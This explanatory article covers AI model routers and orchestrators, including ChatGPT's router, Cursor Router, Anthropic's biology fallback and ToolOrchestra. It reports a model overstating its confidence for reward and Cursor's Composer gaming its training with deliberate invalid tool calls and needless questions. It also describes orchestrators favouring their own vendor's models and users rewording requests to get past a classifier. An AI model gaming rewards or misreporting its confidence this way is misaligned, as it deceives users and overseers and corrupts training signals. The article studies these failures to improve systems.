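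Replacing the single threshold with an equal escalation rate for every language raised average accuracy in English from 61.1% to 62.5% and lowered it by 0.3 to 0.6 points in the other languages. Overall accuracy hardly changed. English had therefore lost the most from the single threshold, although it still had the highest accuracy. Equal access to the large model can also widen the gap in results. In reading comprehension with the Qwen3 models, it lowered accuracy in the worst-served language from 58.1% to 56.3%. A company therefore has to choose between equal access and better results for the languages that do worst, and it has to check accuracy in each language separately.

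### What a model gains by overstating its confidence

The errors described so far are unintentional. But a small model rewarded for every answer the cascade keeps earns the most reward by always stating enough confidence to clear the threshold, whether or not the answer is right.

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, tested whether a language model responds to this kind of incentive. They told the model its true chance of success on each task and offered it a fee for every task a user handed over, whether or not it succeeded. The model could report high or low confidence, and overstating it risked losing the user's trust in the next round. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail, and it almost never understated its chances.

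The effect persisted on real mathematics questions, where the model had to judge its own chances. It was overconfident by 9.6 percentage points when asked outside the game and by 19.2 points inside it. Its confidence also became less informative, as the average difference between its confidence in right and wrong answers fell from 28.5 points to 13.9. A calibration curve can correct a uniform exaggeration, but it can't restore the lost difference between right and wrong answers. From the model's behaviour in the first experiment, Arghal and colleagues calculate that a trusting user would lose 68% of the benefit of an honest agent. Most of that loss would remain even if the user knew exactly how the model exaggerated.

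In these experiments the incentive was in the prompt. A model trained on a reward for being selected would plausibly learn to overstate its confidence, but this is still a theoretical prediction.

A proper scoring rule removes the incentive by making honesty the best policy on average. The Brier score, for example, penalises a model by the squared difference between its stated confidence q and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected penalty is

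p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q, so the penalty is smallest when q = p. A model that is right 80% of the time has an expected penalty of 0.16 if it reports 80% confidence and 0.17 if it reports 90%. *ConfTuner* (2025) proves a similar result for a model that must choose from a fixed list of confidence levels.

If training used only this penalty, a model could avoid it entirely by always giving wrong answers and stating zero confidence. Training therefore also gives a point for each correct answer, as in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). A model that is correct with probability p and reports that confidence honestly then has an expected score of p − p(1 − p) = p², which always rises with accuracy.

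Some other proper scoring rules still have this loophole even with the extra point. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of the logarithmic score, whose penalties have no upper limit. A model that honestly reports a 50% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is worse than the 0 it would get for a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

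Training can also tie the reward directly to a cascade's threshold, t. If a kept answer earns 1 − t when right and loses t when wrong, the expected reward is p − t, where p is the true chance that the answer is right. The model therefore gains from having its answer kept only when p exceeds t. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that averaging a threshold-based reward evenly over all thresholds recovers a form of the Brier score.

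These guarantees can fail when the stated confidence affects which answers get graded. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right, the threshold for keeping its answer is 70%, and only kept answers receive the combined reward. Reporting the true 60% escalates the question and earns nothing, while reporting 70% earns an expected 0.6² − 0.1² = 0.35. If the system also grades the answers it rejects, reporting 60% earns an expected 0.36 and is again the better choice. The small model has already written those answers, so the only extra work is grading them.

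## ChatGPT and Cursor: routers trained on what users do

A company that answers millions of questions a day can record how people react to its answers, even though it can't grade most of them. Some users ask a stronger model to try again, some correct the answer, and some carry on with their work. OpenAI used such reactions to help train the router in ChatGPT. Cursor, which makes a programming tool built around AI agents, trained its router to maximise a measure of user satisfaction. Reactions are plentiful and come from real work, which test questions often don't resemble. But they depend on what users notice, how long they will wait, and how much the company shows them.

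### ChatGPT's automatic switch

GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, included several models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model that worked through a long chain of intermediate steps before answering harder ones, and a router that chose between them. The router based its choice on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and any explicit request such as "think hard about this". Once a user reached a usage limit, smaller versions of the two models took over.

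OpenAI kept training the router on three signals: users switching models by hand, how often people preferred one response to another, and measured correctness. Correctness is the most direct signal, but it can only be measured on questions whose answers someone can check. Preferences can depend on tone or length, as with RouteLLM's votes. A manual switch shows that a user wanted a different model, but users can only switch to models they know about.

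The router failed almost at once. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the next day that it had been out of action for "a chunk of the day", which had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". In the same post, which the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) reproduced, he announced changes to how the router divides questions between the fast model and the reasoning model. He also promised to show users which model was answering and to make it easier to turn on reasoning manually.

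Many users had thought GPT-5 was a single model, and some suspected OpenAI of deceiving them. *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, who believed but could not confirm that the router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models, producing contradictions. He also compared perfecting a router to building a recommendation system as good as Amazon's, which takes many specialists several years.

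### Why free users lost it

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching for the Free plan and for Go, a cheap subscription. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe the change as a way to "maximize choice". Users on both plans would get the fast GPT-5.2 Instant by default and could still select Thinking, the reasoning model, from a menu.

WIRED reported a less flattering explanation, which The Decoder summarises in *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. An unnamed source said the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. Neither the size of the drop nor any test linking it to the router is public.

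The usage figures often quoted with this story are better sourced but older. On 10 August 2025, three days after the launch, Altman wrote that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. Willison (2025) took the starting figures as a sign that few people had ever used the old menu to pick a better model. The figures count people, so they don't show what share of questions went to the reasoning model. They also cover only the first days of the router, which free users had for four months.

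Saving money is another possible motive, since reasoning takes more computing and free users pay nothing towards it. Gizmodo gave this explanation in its headline, *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. OpenAI told WIRED that Free and Go users preferred ordinary chat, and that it might bring the router back for free users once the technology improved. Both explanations could be true, since slow answers cost OpenAI more and annoy some users.

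Paying users soon got less reasoning too. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time at the Light and Standard settings because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It shortened Standard again on 3 February. The January change had also shortened the Extended setting by mistake, and people who chose that setting got less reasoning for 25 days, until OpenAI restored it on 4 February.

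### Who chooses in ChatGPT now

Automatic switching lasted longer for subscribers. In March 2026 it became a setting called "Auto-switch to Thinking". In August, OpenAI gave Plus and Pro users one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for both instant answers and deeper reasoning. This came close to the plan in the GPT-5 system card to merge the fast and reasoning models. The remaining choice was how long the model should think, and on 14 September OpenAI stopped making that choice automatically for Plus and Pro users as well.

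As of late November 2026, ChatGPT subscribers choose their own thinking level from Instant, Medium, High, Extra High and Pro, though the cheaper plans lack the top levels, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. Free and Go users have a default model and a Think button for harder questions. OpenAI's release notes of 7 October list GPT-6 Luna as that default, but its later help page lists GPT-5.6 Luna.

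Users could once influence ChatGPT's router by typing "think harder." In October, OpenAI told Plus and Pro users that such phrases no longer move a question from Instant to a higher level.

Some automatic choices remain:

- Business customers have a setting that lets Instant add thinking when a question seems to need it.
- Subscribers on the $200 Pro plan who use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro move to GPT-5.6 at the Medium level.
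- ChatGPT can return a ready-made answer to a common factual question if it has one with high confidence.
- ChatGPT can still switch models for safety reasons.

Manual choice brings back the problem that the router was supposed to solve. Goldman reports that Altman called the old menu of models a "very confusing mess" in a briefing. A slider is easier to understand than a list of model names, but users still have to recognise when a question is hard. For example, someone who doesn't see the catch in a tax question has no reason to press Think.

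### Cursor's router and its results

Cursor launched Cursor Router in July 2026 for companies on its Teams and Enterprise plans. Cursor reports that about 60% of developers who use its product pick one model for their daily work, so they pay the price of a leading model even for routine edits. The router is a classifier that examines each request before any model runs. It considers the request's context, complexity and subject, and what Cursor knows about each model. Users choose a mode (Intelligence, Balance or Cost) instead of a model, which amounts to choosing the cost weight λ. At launch, only Intelligence and Balance used the new classifier, while Cost kept Cursor's older routing method.

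Cursor trained the classifier on more than 600,000 live requests, with user satisfaction as the reward. Cursor infers satisfaction from how the user responds to the agent's work. Moving on to the next feature counts as strong evidence of success, and correcting the agent counts as strong evidence of failure.

To evaluate the router, Cursor ran A/B tests over millions of requests. An A/B test assigns users or requests to different versions at random and compares the results. Random assignment matters here because developers tend to save their hardest problems for the strongest models, which would make those models look worse in ordinary records. A live test also includes follow-up questions, error messages and long conversations, which most of the benchmarks for learned routers leave out. Cursor reported these results:

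| Option | Cost per commit | User satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Always Claude Fable 5 | $12.69 | Close to Intelligence mode |
| Always Claude Opus 4.8 | $7.34 | Lower than either mode |
| Intelligence mode | $6.76 | About 15% higher than Opus 4.8 |
| Always GPT-5.6 Sol | About the same as Intelligence mode | Similar to Balance mode |
| Balance mode | $4.63 | Higher than Opus 4.8 |

A commit is a set of code changes that a developer saves to a project's history. Cost per commit is a more useful figure than cost per request, because a cheap model may not be cheap overall if it needs several attempts. Cursor says Intelligence mode costs about 60% less than Fable 5, but 47% less per commit. If the 60% refers to cost per request, as Cursor's wording suggests, developers using the router made about a third more requests per commit than those using Fable 5. Compared with Opus 4.8, Balance saved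 about the same on both measures, 36% and 37%.

Commits differ in size and quality, however. A developer who saves the same work in twice as many pieces halves the cost per commit.

Cursor also reports that three large customers saved 30% to 50% in early access, with no loss of quality. It calculated the savings by comparing what the router's requests cost with what the same requests would have cost at Opus 4.8's rates. The calculation doesn't account for what the customers had spent before, or how many tokens Opus would have used for the same work.

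The router costs some customers more than what it replaced. Balance and Intelligence cost about twice as much on average as the Cost mode, according to Cursor's documentation for the launch version. In the launch thread on Cursor's forum, one user reported that the "Auto" setting, which they had thought of as a cheap flat rate, had become Balance and now charged the full price of whichever leading model the router picked.

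### The price of changing models

Routing within a long conversation has a cost that single-question benchmarks don't measure. Each time a developer sends a message, the model processes the whole conversation so far. Providers keep a processed copy, called a cache, and charge less for text that is already in it. Another model can't use that copy, so switching models means paying full price for the entire conversation again.

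At the GPT-6 prices given earlier, Sol costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, and Astra costs five times as much. Suppose cached text costs a tenth of the usual reading price, the conversation is 100,000 tokens long, and each reply is 500 tokens.

| Next reply | Reading | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay with Astra | $0.100 | $0.025 | $0.125 |
| Switch to Sol | $0.200 | $0.005 | $0.205 |
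| Stay with Sol after the switch | $0.020 | $0.005 | $0.025 |
| Return to Astra after its cache has expired | $1.000 | $0.025 | $1.025 |

Switching to a model at a fifth of the price makes the next reply 64% more expensive. By the second reply, the switch has saved money, with a total of $0.23 instead of $0.25. But if the third request is hard and the router goes back to Astra, that one reply costs more than eight replies from Astra without any switching. A router that judges each request as if it were the first will switch too often.

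Cursor trained its router on data in which switching models lost the cache, and its reported savings account for those losses. When a customer asked on the forum whether the router tries to stay with one model during a conversation, a staff member replied only that savings were still significant after counting lost caches.

### What satisfied users miss

Developers move on when the work looks finished, and some will not have tested it. A developer may also give up on the agent and write the code by hand, or find a bug a week later and report it in a new conversation. Unless Cursor's software can recognise these cases, it will record some of them as successes.

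The earlier small and large models are right 80% and 92% of the time. If users notice only a quarter of the wrong answers, they will be satisfied with 95% of the small model's answers (1 − 0.20 × 0.25) and 98% of the large model's (1 − 0.08 × 0.25). A difference of 12 percentage points in accuracy therefore becomes a difference of 3 in the reward.

If the large model is also slower, the reward favours the small model once the wait puts off more than about 3% of the users who would otherwise have been satisfied. If users noticed every error, the threshold would be about 13%. Impatience therefore influences the router most when errors are hard to see.

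A third model might be right only 80% of the time but write such neat and confident answers that users notice just a tenth of its errors. Users would be satisfied with 98% of its answers, the same share as for the large model. More training data would not correct the router's mistake, because its estimate of satisfaction is already accurate.

Cursor also measures the keep rate, the share of the agent's code that is still in the project after some time. The keep rate reflects errors that users find and fix later, but it misses bugs that nobody finds and falls when a team deletes good code because its plans changed. On its forum, Cursor reported no drop in the keep rate during early access. This is better evidence than the satisfaction results, because Cursor trained the router to raise satisfaction, so that score should rise even if it is a flawed measure. Cursor could test the satisfaction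 measure directly by having experts check a random sample of the tasks that users had moved on from.

Cursor has already seen a model learn to exploit this kind of signal. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company trains Composer, its own coding model, on users' reactions. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, Cursor gives users a version of the model, turns their responses into rewards, adjusts the model and checks it on standard tests. In one A/B test of Composer 1.5, this training raised the share of edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

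Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. Cursor had been discarding any example in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed command to read a file. Composer learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, so that the failure didn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as failures.

Composer's second method was to ask clarifying questions in place of risky edits. This was harder to spot because a question is often the right response to an unclear request. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it could not be penalised for code it had not written or for asking unnecessary questions. Without a change to the reward, Composer would have made fewer and fewer edits. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

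Both are clear cases of gaming from inside. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is still harder to get away with in live training than in a simulation, where a cheating model just gets a higher score. Real users want working code and complain when they don't get it, so each exploit in effect serves as a bug report. This is a good argument for failures that users can see, but it offers little protection against a model that learns to write code with well-hidden faults.

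Composer is also one of the models Cursor's automatic mode can choose. Most of the others come from companies that don't train them on Cursor's rewards. If Composer learns to leave users satisfied without solving their problem, it will get a high satisfaction score and the router will send it more requests.

### The operator's own interests

The company that runs a router may profit more from some choices than others. OpenAI owned every model that ChatGPT's router could pick, and subscribers paid the same whichever model was used, so each use of the reasoning model reduced OpenAI's profit. OpenAI also benefits from daily use, especially since it began testing advertisements on the Free and Go plans in February 2026.

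Cursor's position is more complicated because it sells other companies' models alongside its own. SpaceX's $60 billion purchase of Cursor took effect on 14 August 2026, about three weeks after the router's launch, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*. SpaceX also owns xAI, which makes the Grok models. Cursor presented Grok 4.6 as an early example of what the two companies could build together.

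The router has required Grok 4.5 from the beginning. Cursor listed it as a required option in the July release notes, and explains in its documentation that the router needs a capable but inexpensive model for requests that don't call for a leading one. A company that blocks Grok 4.5 therefore can't use the router. By September, Cursor was describing Intelligence mode as choosing among "first-party models in the pool", which seems to mean models from Cursor and its owner.

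An operator has a financial reason to favour its own model even when another is better, though Grok may well be the best inexpensive model for this work. Suppose a customer pays $0.02 for a request whichever model handles it. An outside model costs the operator $0.018, and its own model costs $0.008 to run, so the operator earns an extra cent by using its own. If a right answer is worth $0.50 to the customer, a drop of two percentage points in the success rate loses the customer a cent per request on average. An operator that weighed its own profit equally with its customers' benefit would therefore use its own model even when that model was nearly two points less likely to succeed. A customer would need several thousand graded requests on each model to detect such a difference reliably.

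Customers would also need to know which model answered. The router hides the model's name by default, and Cursor recommends this so that people judge the results on their merits. This is sound practice in an experiment, but in a commercial product it also makes favouritism harder to notice. Administrators can turn the names on. They can also lock employees into automatic mode, where employees can't show dissatisfaction by switching to another model.

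In the forum thread *Which models are behind Cursor Auto mode?*, one customer complained that automatic mode was sending almost every request to Composer 2.5, including hard ones that used to go to Opus. A staff member replied that the available models depend on the customer's plan and on capacity, and that Cursor does not publish the list of models or its thresholds. The complaint is weak evidence because the customer was on an older plan and had inferred the model partly from its speed. Another customer could not use automatic mode because Grok was not on their employer's list of approved models.

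Suppliers can also change the pool of models. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), published on 28 August, announced that the company would stop supplying its models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the final date. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. Without OpenAI's models, Cursor's router would send more requests to the remaining models, including SpaceX's, even if nobody changed how it chooses.

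### Switching to a weaker model for safety

Some routers choose a less capable model for safety. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026, outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and Anthropic concluded that it could substantially help someone trying to build a biological weapon. Smaller AI systems called safety classifiers therefore check requests and answers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when a classifier detects a restricted biology task, the system sends the request to a "fallback" model, Opus 5, which is capable but weaker in biology.

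This router weighs the chance of harm against the inconvenience to honest users. Let r be the probability that a request is dangerous, H the harm if Fable 5 answers a dangerous request, and b the cost of giving an honest user a weaker answer. If the weaker model removed the danger completely, falling back would be the better choice whenever

r·H > (1 − r)·b

When r is small, the threshold is about b/H. If the harm is a million times as large as the inconvenience, the system should fall back on any request with more than a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous. Only an extremely discriminating classifier would put an ordinary biology question below that threshold.

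Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, expecting many false alarms, because it judged that waiting for a better classifier would delay the model by weeks or months for everyone else. It then rewrote the rules that define restricted content, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. On 7 August 2026 it announced that the new classifier had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests.

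The improvement mainly helps people with everyday questions, such as what a lab result means. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests, but the 85% figure measures only how often the system falls back. A classifier that missed more dangerous requests would also produce fewer fallbacks.

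Users can see when a fallback happens, so a person with bad intentions can learn which wording set off the classifier and try another. Hiding the fallback would remove that clue, but an honest user who asked about a medicine would then think a weaker model's answer came from the best one available.

Hidden switching is a particular problem for outside testers, who have to know which model they are measuring. Suppose Fable 5 answers 90% of a set of biology questions correctly, Opus 5 answers 70%, and 30% of the questions trigger a fallback to Opus 5. The tester measures 84%, which is neither model's score. If a change to the classifier alone then cuts fallbacks by 85%, only 4.5% of the questions go to Opus 5 and the score rises to 89%. A tester who could not see the switches might report that Fable 5 had become better at biology.

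The error can be larger in a safety test. If a tester sends 1,000 dangerous requests and gets no dangerous answers, the true rate of such answers is probably below 3 in 1,000, or 0.3%, by a standard rule of thumb. But if 950 of the requests went to the weaker model without the tester's knowledge, only 50 tested the stronger one, and the same rule gives a limit of 6%. The 6% limit is the one that applies if somebody gets past the classifier.

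Testers have had a milder version of this problem with ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, in mid-2026 the Instant setting could pass a question to the Thinking model, and ChatGPT did not always show this when the reasoning was brief. Someone comparing the two settings could therefore have credited Instant with some of Thinking's answers. Labeling each answer with the model that wrote it would let testers separate the results.

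## ToolOrchestra: a small model trained to pick tools and larger models

Cursor's router makes one choice for each request, but many tasks take dozens of steps, and only some of those steps need a strong model. An orchestrator is a language model that chooses among tools and other models repeatedly during a task. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained an orchestrator with only 8 billion parameters. It can search the web, run code, or hand part of a problem to a much larger model such as GPT-5.

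A team mostly from NVIDIA built Orchestrator-8B, which scored slightly higher on three hard tests than GPT-5 did with ordinary tools, at about a third of the cost. However, the reward used to train it can increase with repeated calls to a favoured tool, whether or not those calls help.

### One task, many choices

In each turn, Orchestrator-8B reasons about what to do next, calls a tool and reads the result. It stops when the task ends or after 50 turns. In the main tests it could choose from web search, a search of stored documents, a program that runs Python code, and several language models. Some of the models specialised in mathematics or programming, and four were general-purpose: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B.

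The orchestrator receives a name, a description and a list of parameters for each candidate. To describe a model, Su and colleagues ran it on ten training tasks and had another language model summarise how it did. This keeps vendors from writing flattering descriptions of their own models, but ten tasks show only roughly what a model can do.

Su and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, with reinforcement learning. The model attempted each task eight times, and training made the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. Some tasks came from an existing collection of reasoning problems. About 4,000 others were synthetic tasks in ten fields, such as travel and medicine, that required looking up and changing records in a database. The researchers also varied the available tools and their prices so that the model could not rely on memorising one good combination.

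### The reward, with numbers

A failed attempt earns nothing. A successful one earns

R = p_outcome·outcome + p_cost·cost + p_latency·latency + Σ p_t·calls_t

where calls_t is the number of times the attempt called tool t. Outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Cost and latency enter as negative numbers, so cheaper and faster attempts score higher. The weights p lie between 0 and 1 and represent what a particular user wants.

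Before adding these quantities up, the training program rescales each one within the batch of attempts at the same task:

rescaled value = (value − lowest in batch) / (highest in batch − lowest in batch)

The best attempt on each measure therefore gets 1 and the worst gets 0. If all attempts tie on a measure, the program sets that term to 0.

Suppose a batch has three attempts, with a weight of 1 for outcome and 0.5 for cost. Attempt A succeeds at $0.02, B succeeds at $0.10, and C fails at $0.01. A's rescaled cost score is (0.10 − 0.02)/(0.10 − 0.01), or 0.89, so its reward is 1 + 0.5 × 0.89 = 1.44. B is the most expensive, so its cost score is 0 and its reward is 1.

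Now suppose the user also prefers a certain tool, with a weight of 0.5. A calls it once, B calls it five times and C never does. The rescaled call counts are 0.2, 1 and 0, which adds 0.10 to A's reward and 0.50 to B's.

| Attempt | Solved the task | Cost | Calls to preferred tool | Reward without tool preference | Reward with tool preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | $0.02 | 1 | 1.44 | 1.54 |
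| B | yes | $0.10 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| C | no | $0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B costs five times as much as A, but its repeated calls nearly make up for that. The training method, GRPO, then subtracts the batch's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Without the tool preference, A's result is 1.04 and B's is 0.31, so training reinforces A's choices much more strongly. The preference changes these to 0.74 and 0.68, so training reinforces both attempts almost equally.

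### Paying for calls that add nothing

This weakness is an inference from the formula, which counts calls whether or not they contributed to the answer. If B could call the preferred tool ten times and still spend $0.10 in total, B would overtake A, by 1.50 to 1.49. Su and colleagues do not report that their model made needless calls to collect the reward.

Rescaling can also make small differences count as much as large ones. If the batch held only A and B, A would get the full cost score and B the full tool score, so they would tie at 0.5. They would still tie if B had called the tool twice instead of five times.

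A sample preference in the paper's appendix creates a more practical problem. In it, a company employee has confidential information on a server and wants to avoid outside services as much as possible. The corresponding weights are 1 for local search and for two models the company can host itself, and 0 for everything else, including outcome, cost and latency. Since no weight can be negative, using an outside service doesn't lower the reward. A successful attempt that searched locally five times and then sent a query to a web search engine would get a higher reward than one that searched locally once and kept everything on the server.

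The safeguards in the paper don't prevent this. Failed attempts get zero reward, which stops the model from collecting calls instead of solving the task, and the 50-turn limit caps the total number of calls. Three filters discard batches with nearly identical rewards, badly formatted tool calls, and attempts that produce no valid answer, but none of them limits repeated calls to a preferred tool.

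The test for following preferences has the same flaw. It divides the number of calls to a preferred tool by the number the untrained model made (or by one, if that is larger), so five calls can earn five times the credit of one. Orchestrator-8B scored 46.7 on the exam-question version of this test, ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 at 40.2, but extra calls could account for some of that lead.

There is some evidence that Orchestrator-8B generally makes few calls. Averaged over the three main tests, it made about 8 calls per task, while GPT-5 made about 11 and the untrained Qwen3-8B about 12 with the same tools. These tests did not include requests for particular tools, so the counts don't show how Orchestrator-8B behaves when a user prefers a particular tool.

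A developer could remove most of the incentive by giving the same credit for one call to the preferred tool as for many. A would then score 1.94 and B 1.50. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with ToolOrchestra, explains why adjusting the weights may not be enough. When one goal is much easier than another, a model often maximises the easy one whatever its weight. The paper recommends rewarding the easy goal only after the model has met the harder one. ToolOrchestra gives credit for tool calls only when the model succeeds at the task, but B still gets full credit for its calls however much it spends. ToolOrchestra at least rewards tool preferences deliberately, whereas OpenAI rewarded tool calls by mistake when it trained GPT-5.1.

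### What the training achieved

Su and colleagues used three tests. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) asks expert-level questions in many subjects, and they used only the questions without images. FRAMES has 824 questions that each require information from two to 15 Wikipedia articles. In τ²-Bench, a model has to help simulated customers of airlines, shops and phone companies. The costs below are averages for HLE and FRAMES.

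| System | HLE (%) | FRAMES (%) | τ²-Bench (%) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without tools | 23.4 | 66.3 | not possible | $0.062 |
| GPT-5 with search, code and other basic tools | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | $0.302 |
| GPT-5 with basic tools and other models | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | $0.178 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with basic tools and other models | 34.6 | 72.8 | 76.8 | $0.525 |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B with basic tools and other models | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | $0.276 |
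| Orchestrator-8B | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | $0.092 |

On τ²-Bench, Orchestrator-8B cost $0.103 per task, compared with $0.313 for GPT-5 with basic tools. On the other two tests, it averaged about 8 minutes per task, compared with 20 for GPT-5.

The evidence for Orchestrator-8B's lower cost is stronger than the evidence for its higher scores. On FRAMES, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so its 2.3-point lead over GPT-5 could be due to chance. On τ²-Bench, OpenAI had reported 84.2% for GPT-5, which is higher than Orchestrator-8B's score, but Su and colleagues could not reproduce that figure.

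Orchestrator-8B was trained from Qwen3-8B, which scored only 4.7% on HLE with basic tools. Access to larger models raised that to 30.6% without further training. Training then added another 6.5 points and cut the cost by two-thirds. Most of the score therefore came from the larger models, while training taught the small one to use them more selectively.

The result also depends on which larger models are available. Su and colleagues repeated the tests with models that Orchestrator-8B had not seen in training, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o but not GPT-5. Orchestrator-8B still had the highest scores and the lowest cost of the seven orchestrators, but its τ²-Bench score fell to 48.8% and its cost rose to $0.348.

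Later orchestrators have used different tools or tests, so their scores can't be compared directly with Orchestrator-8B's. *E³-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) scored 26.2% on HLE by delegating to GPT-5-mini, a weaker model than the best ones available to Orchestrator-8B. *AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reached 80% on GAIA, a test of research and tool use, with Gemini 3 Flash. It also tested a cheaper way to make an orchestrator cost-conscious, without changing any parameters. Another model read records of past runs and rewrote the orchestrator's instructions, which cut the average cost by 18.5% and raised the GAIA score by 3 points.

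### Which models untrained orchestrators favour

In the table, GPT-5 did much worse when it could call other models as well as basic tools. Its HLE score fell from 35.1% to 21.2%. An ideal router would have ignored any candidates that didn't help, but GPT-5 called GPT-5-mini 5.6 times per task on average, twice as often as it called another copy of GPT-5. It almost never called models from other developers.

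Su and colleagues had found similar habits in a pilot study of 300 HLE problems. They gave the orchestrator four models to choose from and told it to get the best results at the lowest cost. GPT-5 chose itself or GPT-5-mini in 98% of cases, which looks like favouritism towards its own family. Qwen3-8B chose GPT-5, the strongest and most expensive option, in 73% of cases, which suggests a habit of calling the strongest model regardless of price.

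The pilot can't prove favouritism, though. GPT-5-mini was cheap and capable, and GPT-5 had instructions to save money, so it might have chosen GPT-5-mini even under another name. *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test, with 11 models from seven vendors. It compares how often each model delegated to others from its own vendor with the rate expected from random choice. If a vendor has three of the 11 models, each of them choosing at random among the other ten would pick a model from the same vendor 20% of the time.

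GPT-5.5 delegated to models in its own family 3.65 times as often as chance would predict, though it delegated only 52 times. Gemini 3 Flash did so 1.48 times as often as chance would predict, over 594 delegations. Anthropic's models showed no preference for their own family, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose its own less often than chance would predict. Random choice is an imperfect standard, since a vendor's models may be the best ones for a task.

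In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) changed the model family name shown beside a helper without changing the model behind it. They found that the name alone could alter which helpers an orchestrator relied on.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether better information leads to better choices. With only a list of names, orchestrators picked the best model for the skill they needed 14.2% of the time, not much better than chance. When they could look up each model's past results, this rose to 29.5%. The researchers defined the best model by those same past results, so the orchestrators usually missed the right answer even though they could look it up. When they instead saw a profile assembled from vendors' documents and public leaderboards before they started, they picked the best model only 7.5% of the time.

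Better choices made almost no difference to task scores. On GAIA, the average score was 0.407 when the orchestrators had only names and 0.408 when they could look up results. One likely reason is that they rarely delegated. Even on GAIA, where they delegated most, they averaged 0.41 delegations per task with only names and 0.19 when they could look up results.

### xRouter: a simpler reward and simple habits

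Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *xRouter*, most of whom worked at Salesforce, trained a 7-billion-parameter model either to answer a question itself or to call other models. Its reward has no term for preferred tools:

R = success × (K − λC)

Success is 1 or 0, K is a fixed bonus, C is the total cost of the calls, and λ is the cost weight. If K is 1 and λ is 5 per dollar, attempts A, B and C from the earlier example get 0.90, 0.50 and 0. An unnecessary call can only lower the reward. But the penalty needs to stay moderate. With these values, a correct answer that cost more than $0.20 would score below zero, which is worse than a wrong answer.

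One version of xRouter solved 83% of a set of olympiad problems, compared with 84% when GPT-5 did the routing, at about a ninth of the cost. It compared less favourably with GPT-5-nano, a very cheap model that Qian and colleagues also used as a router without training it for the job. They found that GPT models used as routers mostly answered questions themselves. Averaged over eight tests, the trained router was about 1.5 points more accurate than GPT-5-nano and cost 1.8 times as much.

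Qian and colleagues are unusually frank about what went wrong:

- They had hoped the router would learn to switch models in response to intermediate results, or have several models refine an answer together. It settled on reading the question, picking a model and passing on a reply.
- A higher cost penalty did not reliably save money. On the AIME 2024 mathematics exam, the version with the highest of three penalties was the most expensive.
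- Some small models resisted training. Qwen3-4B kept trying to reason its way to an answer instead of calling for help, and a 3-billion-parameter version of the older Qwen2.5 failed too.
- When the researchers added more candidates, the router tended to choose stronger and more expensive ones.

They attribute the router's simple habits to a lack of exploration. Picking one good model is safe and usually works, so the router doesn't usually try a complicated plan often enough to learn that it works better. They suggest showing a router examples of good plans before reinforcement learning. Their trouble with Qwen3-4B can't be a general limit of the Qwen3 family, since ToolOrchestra started from Qwen3-8B.

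Their experiments also support one of Su and colleagues' findings. When untrained Qwen models acted as routers and delegated a question, they sent more than 75% of their calls to GPT-5.

### E³-Orch: scoring each decision separately

Liu, Luo and colleagues published E³-Orch in September 2026, building more of the planning into the system instead of leaving it to emerge. The orchestrator sets an intermediate goal, called a milestone, splits it into subtasks, and assigns each subtask to a model. It uses the results to set the next milestone. Subtasks that don't depend on each other run at the same time.

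Eurisko assigned credit using records of authorship. During training, E³-Orch instead goes back to a decision, tries several alternatives from the same starting point, and follows each one to the end. It credits each alternative for what happened after it in repeated trials, and the orchestrator has no record of credit to edit.

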